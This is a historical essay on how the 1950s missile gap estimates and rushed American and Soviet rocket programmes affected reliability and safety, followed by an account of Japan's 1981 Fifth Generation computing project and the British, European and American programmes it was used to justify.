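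Air force intelligence had earlier predicted about 500 long-range Soviet bombers. In July 1955 American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers flying over Moscow, and the air force assumed that about twice as many existed. Its analysts then estimated future production from the factory's floor space, assuming that it made bombers in batches of ten. Economists at the CIA instead examined the tail numbers and found some ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently making bombers in batches of five, so the air force's forecast was about double what it should have been.

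The air force resisted this conclusion, since a large Soviet bomber fleet justified a large American one. Then Khrushchev began boasting about his missiles, and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The analysts could now abandon the claim of a large bomber fleet and still believe that Soviet leaders wanted a big force for attacking the United States. In Kaplan's account, air force intelligence essentially kept the same number and replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs".

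In its *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the CIA said that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It blamed the surge of Soviet missile tests and space flights from the summer of 1957, which influenced analysts, legislators and the public. The CIA had a reputation to protect, but its explanation is compatible with Kaplan's, because the surge would have made an inherited number believable.

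The table compares the forecast the agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of Soviet launchers CIA analysts later established, as given by Bird and Bird.

| Date | Actual launchers | Air force forecast | Most agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

Even the low end of the forecast for mid-1961 was 35 times the true number.

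Analysts had reasons to doubt the missile gap well before 1961. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. A panel of outside experts expected the total to reach 30 or 40 by July 1959, but in August it stood at 25, and the panel concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate", not a crash effort. A CIA analyst calculated that deploying 500 missiles on the forecast schedule could take up to half a million construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them. The air force replied that spy planes had not yet photographed most of the country.

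In August 1960 the intelligence agencies conceded, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, that they could not positively identify a single operational Soviet launch site outside the known test range. Their forecasts for mid-1963 still ranged from 200 to 700 missiles. Analysts can always attribute missing evidence to poor coverage, and these forecasts matched the interests of the services that made them. The air force, which would operate the American missiles, gave the highest figure, while the army and navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Senator Symington got his claims of hidden Soviet tests from Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile.

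Khrushchev encouraged the belief in a missile gap. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs. When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles hardly mattered: "The important thing was that Americans believed in our power."

### How Corona corrected the forecasts

Eisenhower approved the Corona spy satellite in February 1958. It was meant to photograph the Soviet Union and drop its film in a capsule that an aircraft would catch over the Pacific. The CIA and the air force hid Corona inside a public programme called Discoverer, which the government described as engineering and biomedical research. One Discoverer carried four mice to support this cover story, but it fell into the ocean with the mice aboard.

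None of the first twelve Discoverers, launched between February 1959 and June 1960, returned a capsule. Eight of them carried cameras, but only five of those reached orbit. On some flights the film tore in the vacuum, and Kodak had to make it on a tougher plastic base. Discoverer 13, which carried no camera, returned the first capsule in August 1960. A week later Discoverer 14 returned 20 pounds of film covering more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 spy flights, which had ended that May.

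Corona was rushed and its early record was terrible, but it produced a very valuable result. Its managers could accept the failures because no one was on board and they learned something from each flight that helped with the next. The missile gap was another reason to persist, though they could not say so in public.

The first pictures were too coarse to count missiles, but they covered so much ground that analysts could begin to rule out suspected sites. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, reported that the Soviet ICBM force was practically non-existent. That summer better photographs showed what a real launch complex looked like. In September the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the agencies' estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The agencies reasoned that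 around 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of the cumbersome first missiles and wait for a smaller one. The air force dissented and put the figure at about 50.

According to Bird and Bird, the United States was ahead in missiles by 1961 and probably had been since 1959. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the air force's missile programme, argued in Time's *A Decade of Deadly Birds* that the gap had failed to appear only because the Soviet Union built fewer missiles than it could have. That is a fair defence of the 1957 estimate, which described what Soviet factories could do, but not of the 1960 forecast, because by then, as the defence secretary told Congress, the agencies were estimating what Soviet leaders intended.

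The correction came too late to affect the 1960 election, in which John Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, but the administration still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

### From a deadline to concurrency

Forecasts that Soviet missiles might destroy the American bombers by 1959 or 1960 gave engineers a deadline for building American missiles, and the usual way of developing a weapon was too slow to meet it. The air force normally had a manufacturer build a prototype aircraft, tested it at length, had the faults corrected and only then ordered it in quantity. Johnson (2002), in *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation, 1945–1965*, describes how Schriever instead chose concurrency, in which every element of the missile was designed at the same time as the factory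 tooling, the launch sites and the crew training.

Suppose a missile needs three years of design, two of flight testing and three of production and construction. Doing these in sequence takes eight years. If work on the factory and bases starts in the second year, the first missiles may be ready in five years. Now suppose a flight in the fourth year shows that a component needs seven volts instead of five. In the sequential programme, engineers change the drawings and a few prototypes. In a concurrent programme, where the stages overlap, they may also have to alter forty finished missiles, the test equipment at ten launch sites and the crews' manuals. If they miss one missile, it can fail even though the design is now correct.

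In the rush to fix problems with the Atlas missile, contractors and launch crews modified missiles without recording the changes, so the missile on the pad no longer matched its drawings. Each fault also meant discarding tooling, rebuilding bases and retraining crews, and costs rose enormously.

Missiles were harder to test than aircraft because every flight destroyed the missile. Ramo-Wooldridge, the company that advised Schriever on engineering, calculated that a missile needed a 90 percent success rate in ideal conditions to have an even chance of working in war. Each major subsystem could therefore fail only 2 or 3 percent of the time. If a missile has four subsystems that each work 97.5 percent of the time, for example, all four will work together on about 90 percent of flights. But to be 95 percent confident that one subsystem works at least 97.5 percent of the time, engineers need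 119 tests in a row without a failure. No missile programme could fly that often, so the engineers had to rely on thorough ground testing, which takes time.

Concurrency, however, predated the false estimate. By October 1954, three years before Sputnik, Schriever's planners had a calendar that applied it to every component, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They were responding to a real Soviet missile programme. In the summer of 1957 the Defense Department slowed work on American missiles by restricting overtime, and it lifted the limits after Sputnik, as Jacob Neufeld recounts in his official history, *Ballistic Missiles in the United States Air Force* (1990). In response to Sputnik and the estimates that followed, the government started or sped up work on about a dozen strategic weapons at once, just as the first test failures were giving reasons to slow down.

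### Launches and failures

The most public failure came on 6 December 1957, when a Vanguard rocket rose about four feet, lost thrust and exploded. The engineers had planned the flight as a test, the first with all three stages working. After Sputnik the White House announced it as a satellite launch, so an ordinary development failure became a national humiliation. Vanguard had begun in 1955, and there is little sign that Sputnik made the rocket worse.

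The army prepared its satellite launcher more hurriedly. Wernher von Braun's team had it ready in under three months, because they had already flown most of the rocket in earlier tests, and put Explorer 1 into orbit on 31 January 1958. The launcher succeeded in only three of its six attempts.

| Programme | Begun | Flights counted | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard satellites | 1955 | 1957–59 | 11 | 3 |
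| Atlas A test missiles | Early 1950s | 1957–58 | 8 | 3 |
| Corona camera flights to Discoverer 14 | 1958 | 1959–60 | 9 | 1 |
| Ranger moon probes | 1959 | 1961–65 | 9 | 3 |
| Saturn I rocket | 1958 | 1961–65 | 10 | 10 |

Atlas did little better in its next two series of tests. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that five missiles exploded in a row, the last of them six months before Atlas was due to enter service. The operational version, Atlas D, succeeded 68 percent of the time. Of its thirteen failures, five came from random failures of parts, four from mistakes by personnel, two from design flaws and two from the engines, which suggests that quality control and training were bigger problems than the design.

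The air force told Congress that its missiles were nearly 80 percent reliable. In April 1960 Colonel Ray Soper, one of Schriever's deputies, privately called this "optimistically inaccurate" and put the true figure at 56 percent. General Charles Terhune, Schriever's former technical director, observed that aircraft crews find faults because they want to stay alive, whereas with missiles there was "even a tendency to leave it alone so it won't blow up". In October the Strategic Air Command reported having had "zero probability" of launching an Atlas and hitting a target. The command also asked for many more B-52 bombers, which gave it a motive to make the missile look bad.

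An Atlas had already wrecked its test site in California in March 1960, and a Titan, the air force's other large missile, did the same in December. Three inquiries followed within about six months. In November 1960 an air force board blamed inadequate testing and training and weak control over quality and design changes. A Defense Department study of May 1961 criticised the rushed test schedules, and a Senate subcommittee called them too optimistic. The air force's own finding carries particular weight because the service was criticising a programme it was eager to expand.

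Ranger, a series of NASA probes meant to photograph the moon before crashing into it, failed six times before it succeeded. Launch rocket failures stranded the first two near the earth. The third missed the moon, the fourth hit the far side without sending any data, and the fifth lost power. A NASA board then found serious weaknesses in how the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California had designed and tested the probes, and the agency delayed the next launch by about a year. Ranger 6 still reached the moon in February 1964 with cameras that didn't work, but the last three probes succeeded. Haste was only part of the trouble. Engineers had also baked the early probes at high temperature to avoid carrying microbes to the moon, and the heat probably damaged their electronics.

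### Haste on the Soviet side

After the first Sputnik's success, Khrushchev wanted another spectacular launch in time for the fortieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November. Korolev's engineers had less than a month. Boris Chertok, one of his deputies, recalled in his memoirs that they built Sputnik 2 without even a preliminary design. It went up on 3 November with a dog named Laika on board and no means of bringing her back. Soviet reports suggested that she had lived for several days, but in 2002 the Russian scientist Dimitri Malashenkov disclosed that she had died within hours, after the cabin overheated. The launch still achieved its political purpose, since few outsiders could tell that the temperature control had failed.

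The worst accident of the missile race happened on 24 October 1960 at the Tyuratam test range in Kazakhstan, as crews prepared the first R-16, the smaller missile that Soviet leaders were waiting for. The Soviet Union was in fact behind by then, and Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of its missile forces, wanted the test done quickly. When the fuelled rocket developed faults, he had crews repair it on the pad without draining it, and sat nearby to watch. An electrical command started the second-stage engine, and its flame burned through the tanks below. Nedelin died, and estimates of the other deaths range from about seventy to well over a hundred.

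A commission under Leonid Brezhnev found a fault in the control system. It also found that the test's managers had been overconfident and had made some decisions hastily, without working out the consequences. This evidence is unusually direct because official investigators, writing in secret soon after the event, connected the haste to the deaths.

Moscow radio reported that Nedelin had died in an air crash. American analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into the test range, then three months without a launch, and gradually worked out what had happened. The Soviet public did not learn the truth until 1989. The secrecy spared the government embarrassment, but it kept most engineers outside the programme, in both countries, from learning from the accident.

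### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

In 1967 each country lost a crew in its newest spacecraft. Both accidents were part of the race to the moon, which Kennedy's 1961 decision had started, so they are only indirectly connected to Sputnik.

On 27 January 1967 a fire in an Apollo command module killed Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee during a launch-pad rehearsal. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, which makes many materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards and took at least ninety seconds to remove. Because the rocket held no fuel, NASA had not classed the test as hazardous.

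The review board that NASA appointed listed the conditions that led to the fire as the oxygen, combustible materials in the cabin, vulnerable wiring and plumbing, and poor provision for escape and rescue. It concluded that the Apollo team had neglected "certain mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety". The board did not list schedule pressure as a condition, but other findings suggest hurry. The manufacturer, North American Aviation, delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders not carried out, and issued another 623 afterwards. Atlas had also changed faster than its records were updated.

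Managers had also received warnings. In late 1965 Samuel Phillips, who had moved from the Minuteman programme to run Apollo, sent North American a harsh review of its delays, costs and workmanship. In 1966 an executive at General Electric wrote to the manager of the spacecraft programme about the danger of fire, as Charles Murray and Catherine Bly Cox recount in *Apollo* (1989). The flight director Gene Kranz recalled telling his staff after the accident that they had been too eager to keep to the schedule. His recollection supports the view that haste contributed to the accident, but it is weaker evidence than the delivery records. NASA redesigned the hatch and much of the cabin, and flew no crew for 21 months.

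Soyuz 1 gives stronger grounds for suspecting haste. No Soviet cosmonaut had flown since March 1965, while the Americans had flown ten crews in their two-seat Gemini craft. Soviet engineers had attempted to fly three Soyuz craft without crews. One went off course on its return and destroyed itself, one never left the pad, and the third came down with a hole burned in its heat shield. Officials nevertheless approved an ambitious mission in which cosmonauts would move between two docked craft. Vladimir Komarov took off alone in the first craft on 23 April 1967. One of its solar panels failed to open, and controllers cancelled the second launch and ordered him home. His main parachute stuck in its container, the reserve tangled, and he died when the capsule hit the ground.

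The state commission traced the crash to the parachute and its container, according to Asif Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo* (2000). This finding did not explain why a man was flying on a craft that had yet to complete a proper test flight. The three failed tests are enough evidence that the craft was not ready for a crew. A popular story also holds that engineers listed 203 faults in a memorandum that their superiors suppressed, but it rests mainly on one man's much later recollection.

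### Nuclear safety

In a nuclear missile, measures that make an ordered launch more certain can also make an accidental one more likely.

Minuteman was the most reliable American missile of the period, but its first launch-control design had dangerous flaws. The missiles were grouped in squadrons of fifty, and crews could not fire only some of them. A squadron could still be launched if an attack destroyed most of the control centres, which improved the chance of retaliation but weakened the protection against a rogue crew. Small surges of electricity could also imitate the pulses that moved the launch switches, and enough of them might have fired a whole squadron without anyone turning a key. In his memoir, *Doomsday Delayed* (2008), John Rubel, a senior research official at the Pentagon, describes his efforts to have these flaws corrected. Eric Schlosser also tells the story in *Command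 and Control* (2013).

The air force resisted changes, partly because they would take time and money. An independent review upheld Rubel's concerns. Declassified papers of the Fletcher Committee (2016) show that in August 1961 engineers were studying stronger protection against accidental launch and a way to select individual missiles. Contractors were already building silos in Montana, so engineers had to redesign the launch equipment during construction, when changes cost the most. Concurrency directly affected safety here, though the all-or-nothing launch seems to have come more from a theory of how to fight a war than from haste.

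A year later, the Cuban missile crisis led the air force to ready missiles within days. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan drew partly on unit records from the time to reconstruct how the air force put its first Minuteman missiles on alert in Montana in late October 1962. The safeguards required two separate control centres to agree to a launch, but only one was ready. Officers and contractors improvised a way for that centre to launch by itself, which removed one of the missiles' main protections. In California, crews fitted nuclear warheads to missiles at a test base, and the air force then went ahead with a scheduled test launch of an unarmed Atlas from the same base. No missiles were fired by accident.

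After Sputnik, the United States agreed to station medium-range missiles in Europe and eventually sent 105 to Britain, Italy and Turkey. Members of Congress who toured European bases in 1960 were alarmed to find allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs with only one American sentry guarding them. Engineers at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, had been working on an electronic lock that would keep a weapon from arming without a code. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe.

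Many officers disliked the locks because they feared a weapon might fail to arm when it was needed. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later claimed that the Strategic Air Command had set the codes on its missiles to eight zeros. The air force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code. If Blair was right, the locks added very little protection to those missiles for years after they were installed.

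### The case against the charge of neglect

American officials had taken reliability seriously well before Sputnik. In 1952 the Defense Department set up the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment, known as AGREE, because so much military electronics broke down. In 1955 the air force held a symposium on unreliable rockets. According to figures from test centres presented there, two thirds of failures were due to electronic parts such as tubes and wires. In its report of June 1957, AGREE told the services to specify in contracts how long equipment must run between failures on average, and to have manufacturers prove it in tests before the services accepted delivery.

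The programmes acted on this advice, though not all at once. On Atlas, engineers tested components until they broke, fired engines with the missile held down and collected failure reports in a central database. On Minuteman, the air force paid suppliers heavily to make electronic parts that would fail about a hundred times less often than ordinary ones. From the autumn of 1959 it also used configuration control, under which a board had to approve every change and tie it to the drawings, the hardware and the budget. Johnson credits this system, together with solid fuel, with keeping Minuteman on schedule and within budget. To save a year, Minuteman's managers also took the risk of testing all three stages together on the first flight, which succeeded.

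NASA spent lavishly on testing for Apollo. When the F-1 engine of the Saturn V moon rocket burned unstably, engineers ran about 2,000 full-scale tests. In some of them, they set off small bombs inside a running engine to see whether it would recover. NASA also built a test site in Mississippi to fire the rocket's lower stages before shipping them. All thirteen Saturn Vs reached orbit. NASA took care over its rockets, although it overlooked the danger of fire in the Apollo cabin.

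Early failure rates do not show that Sputnik made rockets worse and, taken at face value, suggest that the later programmes were better. The air force began the Thor missile in 1955, and its first four launches, between January and August 1957, all failed. Atlas's first two flights also failed before Sputnik went up. Saturn I, begun after Sputnik, never failed.

Comparing rockets built before and after Sputnik cannot firmly establish how haste affected reliability. The later engineers had learned from the earlier failures, and the earlier rockets were also hurried, so they don't show how reliable unhurried work would have been. The samples are also tiny. A rocket with a true success rate of 50 percent would still do as badly as Atlas A, with three successes or fewer in eight flights, more than a third of the time. Failure counts also depend on how failure is defined. Air & Space Forces Magazine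 credits Thor with only nine failures in 140 launches up to April 1964, a total that must exclude many of its early test flights. Atlas succeeded in 477 of 576 launches over its whole life, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day of the Atlas*, but it was unreliable when it first went on alert.

The inquiries and internal papers are better evidence, and they suggest the problem was timing more than total spending. Atlas got strict control of its design changes only in 1960, after the missile had entered service. Ranger got a thorough review only after five failures, and Apollo got a new hatch only after three astronauts had died. Minuteman is the main exception on reliability, and its managers could learn from Atlas's failures. They had no earlier system to learn from for its launch controls, which were corrected only after an outsider objected.

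## Japan's Fifth Generation announcement and the programmes it was used to justify, 1981 to 1985

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented its Fifth Generation project to foreign officials and computer scientists at a conference in Tokyo. Over the next two and a half years, American, British and European officials started large computing programmes of their own.

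### A plan for computers that reason

Engineers grouped computers into generations by their parts. The first used vacuum tubes, the second transistors and the third integrated circuits, which hold many components on one chip. By the late 1970s American firms could put a whole processor on a chip, a technique called very large scale integration (VLSI). MITI's planners defined the fifth generation mainly by what it would do. Its computers would store knowledge as facts and rules, draw conclusions from them, and communicate with people through speech, ordinary language and pictures.

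The planners based the project on logic programming. In most programming, a person writes the steps that the computer must take. In logic programming, the person writes down what is true and the computer finds the steps, as in this program of three lines:

```
parent(aiko, ken).
parent(ken, yui).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines mean that Aiko is a parent of Ken and Ken is a parent of Yui. The third means that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z. The capital letters stand for any person, ":-" means "if", and the comma between the two conditions means "and".

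Suppose someone asks for Yui's grandparent. The program does not state who that is, so the computer uses the third line to look for an X and a Y such that X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Yui. It finds in the first line that Aiko is Ken's parent and in the second that Ken is Yui's parent, so it answers Aiko. It can also use the same three lines to find Aiko's grandchildren, although nobody wrote steps for doing that.

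The computer needed three successful matches to reach the answer, and each counts roughly as one "logical inference", the unit the designers used to measure speed. It might also have tried Ken as the grandparent and failed, because the program lists no children of Yui. With thousands of rules, most attempts fail in this way and the search becomes slow. The Japanese planners therefore wanted many processors to try different possibilities at once. This is hard because conditions often share an unknown, like Y here, so the processors working on them have to keep exchanging results.

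*Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, Gaines's account from the project's early years, describes MITI's plan for ten years of work in three phases. Work began in April 1982 at the new Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), to which companies lent 40 researchers. The first machine, due in December 1983, would make one inference at a time, at 30,000 a second. A parallel machine would follow in late 1984, and later versions would reach a billion inferences a second.

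Estimates of the planned cost vary widely. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) gives $500 million, while *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987) gives about £700 million, more than twice as much at the exchange rates of the time. The higher figure may include money that MITI hoped companies would add. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the actual investment at 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million at 130 yen to the dollar. At the 1982 rate of about 250 yen to the dollar, the same sum is only $217 million. MITI probably spent around half of what foreigners had expected.

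Nearly all the foreign decisions came before ICOT's first machine was even due.

| Programme | Decision | Sum | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPRIT (European Community) | Pilot approved December 1982, first main phase February 1984 | About 1.5 billion ECU over five years | Half the Community, half companies |
| Alvey (Britain) | Approved April 1983 | £350 million over five years | Government £200 million, companies £150 million |
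| MCC (United States) | Opened September 1983 | About $300 million over eight years | Member companies |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | Plan issued October 1983 | About $600 million in the first five years | Defense Department |

The ECU was the European Community's unit of account, worth a little under 60 British pence at the time.

In 1983 foreigners could judge the Fifth Generation only by its documents and MITI's reputation, whereas Sputnik had proved that a Soviet rocket could reach orbit. Many also confused it with a separate eight-year project that MITI had started in January 1982 to build a very fast machine for scientific calculation, which would compete directly with American supercomputers. Much of the press treated the two as one, as Gaines complained, so the more distant and speculative Fifth Generation looked like an immediate commercial threat.

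### The case for alarm

Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck made the fullest case for alarm in *The Fifth Generation* (1983). Feigenbaum was a Stanford computer scientist who had pioneered expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. McCorduck had written a history of artificial intelligence. They argued that knowledge was replacing land, labour and materials as the source of national wealth, and that Japan had to compete in knowledge because it had few natural resources. If Japanese companies came to control the machines that processed knowledge, they wrote, Japan would become "the dominant industrial power in the world", and the United States might become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They called for a large American project, which they said was essential to national defence.

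Japan's record made this believable. Its companies had beaten American ones in cars and consumer electronics, and had overtaken them in memory chips within about ten years. Fujitsu announced a 64-kilobit memory chip in 1978 and a 256-kilobit prototype two years later. The argument also held if ICOT achieved only part of what it promised, because Japanese firms would still gain a generation of engineers trained in methods that few companies elsewhere were using.

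According to Ringrose's *The Bureaucratic Imperative* (1994), the British delegation had gone to Tokyo hoping to arrange joint ventures between British and Japanese firms. MITI was not interested, but it was keen to recruit British academics. The civil servants came home "deeply shaken", afraid that Britain would lose its best researchers and convinced that it needed its own programme.

There were good reasons for doubt. The United States was still ahead of Japan in almost every important part of computing, including basic research. In an October 1983 review of the book, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum pointed out that the Japanese ambitions closely resembled claims the American researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had made in 1958. Simon and Newell had told an audience with close military ties that thinking machines already existed, and predicted that a computer would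 be world chess champion within ten years. American military funders cut support for artificial intelligence in the 1970s after such promises failed.

Garvey connects those broken promises to the alarm of 1983. Feigenbaum could no longer raise money by promising intelligent machines, but he could warn that Japan would build them. In Tokyo he had given an invited speech praising the project and calling for more international collaboration. On his return he toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. MITI's planners had consulted him and drawn loosely on his expert systems, so he was warning about a version of his own research. He fits the description of a policy entrepreneur about as well as anyone in the Sputnik story. Asked years later about DARPA's programme, he said the book "definitely helped sell that project".

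### Strategic Computing and its changing rival

The Advanced Research Projects Agency, founded after Sputnik, added "Defense" to its name in 1972 and became DARPA. Robert Kahn took over its computing office in 1979. He believed that chip design, new computer architectures and artificial intelligence were ready for rapid progress, and that a decade of tight budgets had left good university researchers short of money. In autumn 1981 he proposed a large new programme to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, just as MITI was unveiling its own.

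*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reconstructs what happened next from interviews and from papers, many of them kept in former staff members' attics and basements. DARPA commissioned the book but later withdrew its support, so it is not an official history. Cooper thought that Japan mainly wanted computers that could translate languages, and that the project posed no major threat to the United States. But he saw it as what Roland and Shiman call "a potent political lever" for getting new money. Over the next year, the stated reason for the programme changed more than the research did.

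| Draft | Main argument | Cost | Military uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1982 | Competition with Japan | $648–730 million over six years | One or two at most in that period |
| May 1983 | Soviet military power | $689 million for the first of two phases | Underwater vehicle, pilot's assistant, battle management |
| October 1983 | Needs of the armed forces, plus economic strength | About $600 million over five years | Land vehicle, pilot's assistant, battle management |

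All three drafts proposed faster chips, computers with many processors, and artificial intelligence to run on them. Kahn had wanted to fund that research and let the uses emerge. Cooper wanted specific products and dates because members of Congress and their aides, whom he had consulted privately, liked the idea but told him to bring a clear, hard-hitting proposal.

The money available was for defence. In 1981 President Reagan asked for $32.6 billion more for the next year's defence budget than President Carter had proposed, and Cooper's superior, Richard DeLauer, told him that Reagan planned to double military spending in five years. Cooper was also an assistant secretary of defense and helped to plan the build-up. Japan was an economic rival but also an ally, so it was a weaker justification for this money than the Soviet Union. In March 1983 Reagan announced the missile defence research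 that became the Strategic Defense Initiative. Cooper, who claimed to have named that programme, gave Kahn's plan a similar name, Strategic Computing. When Kahn went into hospital that September, Cooper had a new colleague, Lynn Conway, rewrite the plan around its military uses.

The result was DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), which requested $50 million for fiscal year 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986. The last sum was about a quarter of DARPA's 1981 budget. The executive summary does not mention Japan, but the phrase "New-Generation Computing Technology" in the subtitle obviously echoes the name of the Japanese project. Cooper and his colleagues changed the order of their argument when speaking to computer scientists, starting with money for research, then moving to staying ahead of Japan, and ending with the products for the armed forces.

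The programme's aim predated Japan's announcement, but the spending was new, adding about $1 billion over ten years to DARPA's existing computing budget. The internal draft of September 1982 is harder to interpret, because it gives Japan as the reason but the man who had asked for it did not believe that Japan was much of a threat. Roland and Shiman list the announcement as the third influence on Kahn, after his faith in computers and his belief that the technology was ready. The announcement probably made Congress easier to persuade. The military build-up better explains why so much money was available and why the programme promised robot vehicles rather than, say, translation.

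### MCC and the law on joint research

American companies responded faster than the government, and at their own expense. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, recalled that he "got on the horn and started screaming" when he heard about the Japanese plan. He wrote to the heads of computer companies, and partly in response, William Norris, chairman of Control Data Corporation, gathered eighteen industry leaders in Orlando, Florida, early in 1982. They agreed to form the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), in which competing firms would share the cost of research.

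Nineteen companies had joined when MCC opened, by Roland and Shiman's count. Each paid $150,000 to join, a fee that later rose to $1 million, and then chose which research to support. The research covered software, computer architecture, chip packaging, and computer-aided design and manufacturing. MCC held the patents, but for three years only the companies that had funded a project could use its results.

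IBM and AT&T declined to join the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Both had recently been through long antitrust cases, and rivals that did research together risked being sued for restraining competition and having to pay three times the harm done. In 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which limited this liability to the actual harm for joint ventures that registered with the government. By 1991 more than 173 had registered. The law made such consortia safer, but MCC, the first of them, had already been open for a year when it passed.

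Dertouzos and Norris acted within months of the Tokyo conference, so the link to it is fairly direct. But American firms were already moving towards joint research. In 1979 the Defense Department had begun a $320 million programme on military chips with six main contractors, and in 1982 forty companies set up a separate body to pay for university research on semiconductors. Japan had also been a model before the Fifth Generation. In the 1970s MITI had arranged for rival Japanese firms to develop memory chips together, and American companies already had reason to copy this approach when the project was announced, because they were losing sales to the resulting chips.

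### The Alvey programme

MITI sent its invitation to Britain's Department of Industry in September 1981. That same month, the board that distributed engineering money for Britain's research council was planning to cut its support for microelectronics by a quarter over five years. Laurence Clarke of the electronics company GEC and David Thomas of the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory set out to stop the cut. The council told them that extra money would have to come from a higher body, which would want a national initiative. Meanwhile, two academics, Donald Michie and Robert Kowalski, were pressing for a special programme in artificial intelligence. British researchers therefore already needed money and had part of a proposal before anyone flew to Tokyo.

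In November, after the delegation returned, Clarke suggested a workshop to the civil servant who had led it. The delegation joined other officials and academics for the workshop near Oxford in January 1982. After four days they proposed a five-year, £250 million programme with artificial intelligence as its only focus. When the delegation reported to industry at a London hotel later that month, company directors agreed that Britain needed a programme but rejected this one because academics and officials had designed it without them. Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, then set up a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom. The committee had no academic member until the omission became clear at its first meeting.

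Public statements from the time present the committee as a response to the Japanese programme. In July 1982, the industry minister John Butcher told Parliament that the term "fifth generation" came from Japan, that British support for such work was "rather fragmentary", and that the committee would advise on what more to do (Hansard, 1982). *UK response to the 'fifth generation'* (Alvey, 1983) also describes the committee as a response to Japan.

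Artificial intelligence was central to the Japanese plan and to the January proposal, but the committee proposed only £26 million for it out of a total of £352 million. It proposed £115 million for chips and the tools for designing them, and £70 million for software engineering. GEC and other large electronics companies had dominated the discussion. The man who drafted the section on chips had already helped to write the equivalent paper for ESPRIT, and told Ringrose that the quickest method was to take the European text and "edit out the things that had to do with Siemens or Thomson".

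Officials shaped the rest of the programme to suit their ministers and themselves. Margaret Thatcher's government opposed subsidies to industry but would pay for basic research. However, money for a purely basic research programme would have gone through the education department. Civil servants at the Department of Industry therefore proposed "pre-competitive" research, which was too far from the market to count as a subsidy. Companies would still carry it out and pay half the cost. One official called this "an ingenious solution to convince non-interventionist Ministers".

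The plan still nearly failed when the industry secretary, Patrick Jenkin, presented it to Thatcher. She responded with what he later described as an hour of "vintage Thatcher tirade". Jenkin asked Arnold Weinstock, the head of GEC, to assure her that industry would pay its share, and two weeks later she approved the plan. Jenkin announced it to Parliament on 28 April 1983. Keliher gives the government's contribution as £110 million from the Department of Industry, £50 million from the research council and £40 million from the Ministry of Defence.

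According to Ringrose, none of that £200 million was new money, because the three bodies had to find it in their existing budgets. The Ministry of Defence even expected to save money, because it had been considering its own chip programme, which it would have funded alone. Departments could still have increased spending on advanced computing by taking money from other fields, but the £200 million did not add to total government spending.

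Of the four programmes, Alvey has the clearest link to the Tokyo announcement. A visit led to a briefing, then a committee and finally a programme, at a time when the research council was planning cuts. I doubt a government so hostile to intervention would have acted in 1983 without some outside shock. But the announcement had much less effect on what the programme paid for.

### ESPRIT and the question of who came first

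The European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technology, or ESPRIT, paid companies and universities in different European countries to do research together. Writers disagree about whether it was a response to Japan's plan. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, says the European Commission set it up in response to the Tokyo conference, where delegations concluded that Japan organised industrial research better and might come to lead the world in computing. Garvey traces it to the size of DARPA's budget. Keliher says it predated the Fifth Generation and was in no way a response.

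The dates support Keliher's account. A forecasting group within the Commission recommended a programme of that name in 1980. That year the commissioner for industry, Etienne Davignon, invited the heads of twelve large European electronics firms to discuss the state of their industry. He first suggested joint manufacturing, which they refused, and then sharing research that was far enough from the market to be less sensitive. More than a hundred experts, mostly from industry, went to Brussels to work out the details.

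The Commission published its proposal in May 1982. In December ministers approved a pilot worth 11.5 million ECU, and about 70 percent of the money went to the twelve companies whose staff had helped design it. The Commission asked for the main programme in May 1983, five months before DARPA issued its final plan, so Garvey's explanation cannot account for ESPRIT's origin. Treleaven's could account for part of its success, since ministers approved the spending after the Tokyo conference, when Japan was already a familiar argument for such spending. ESPRIT eventually cost 4.7 billion ECU over ten years.

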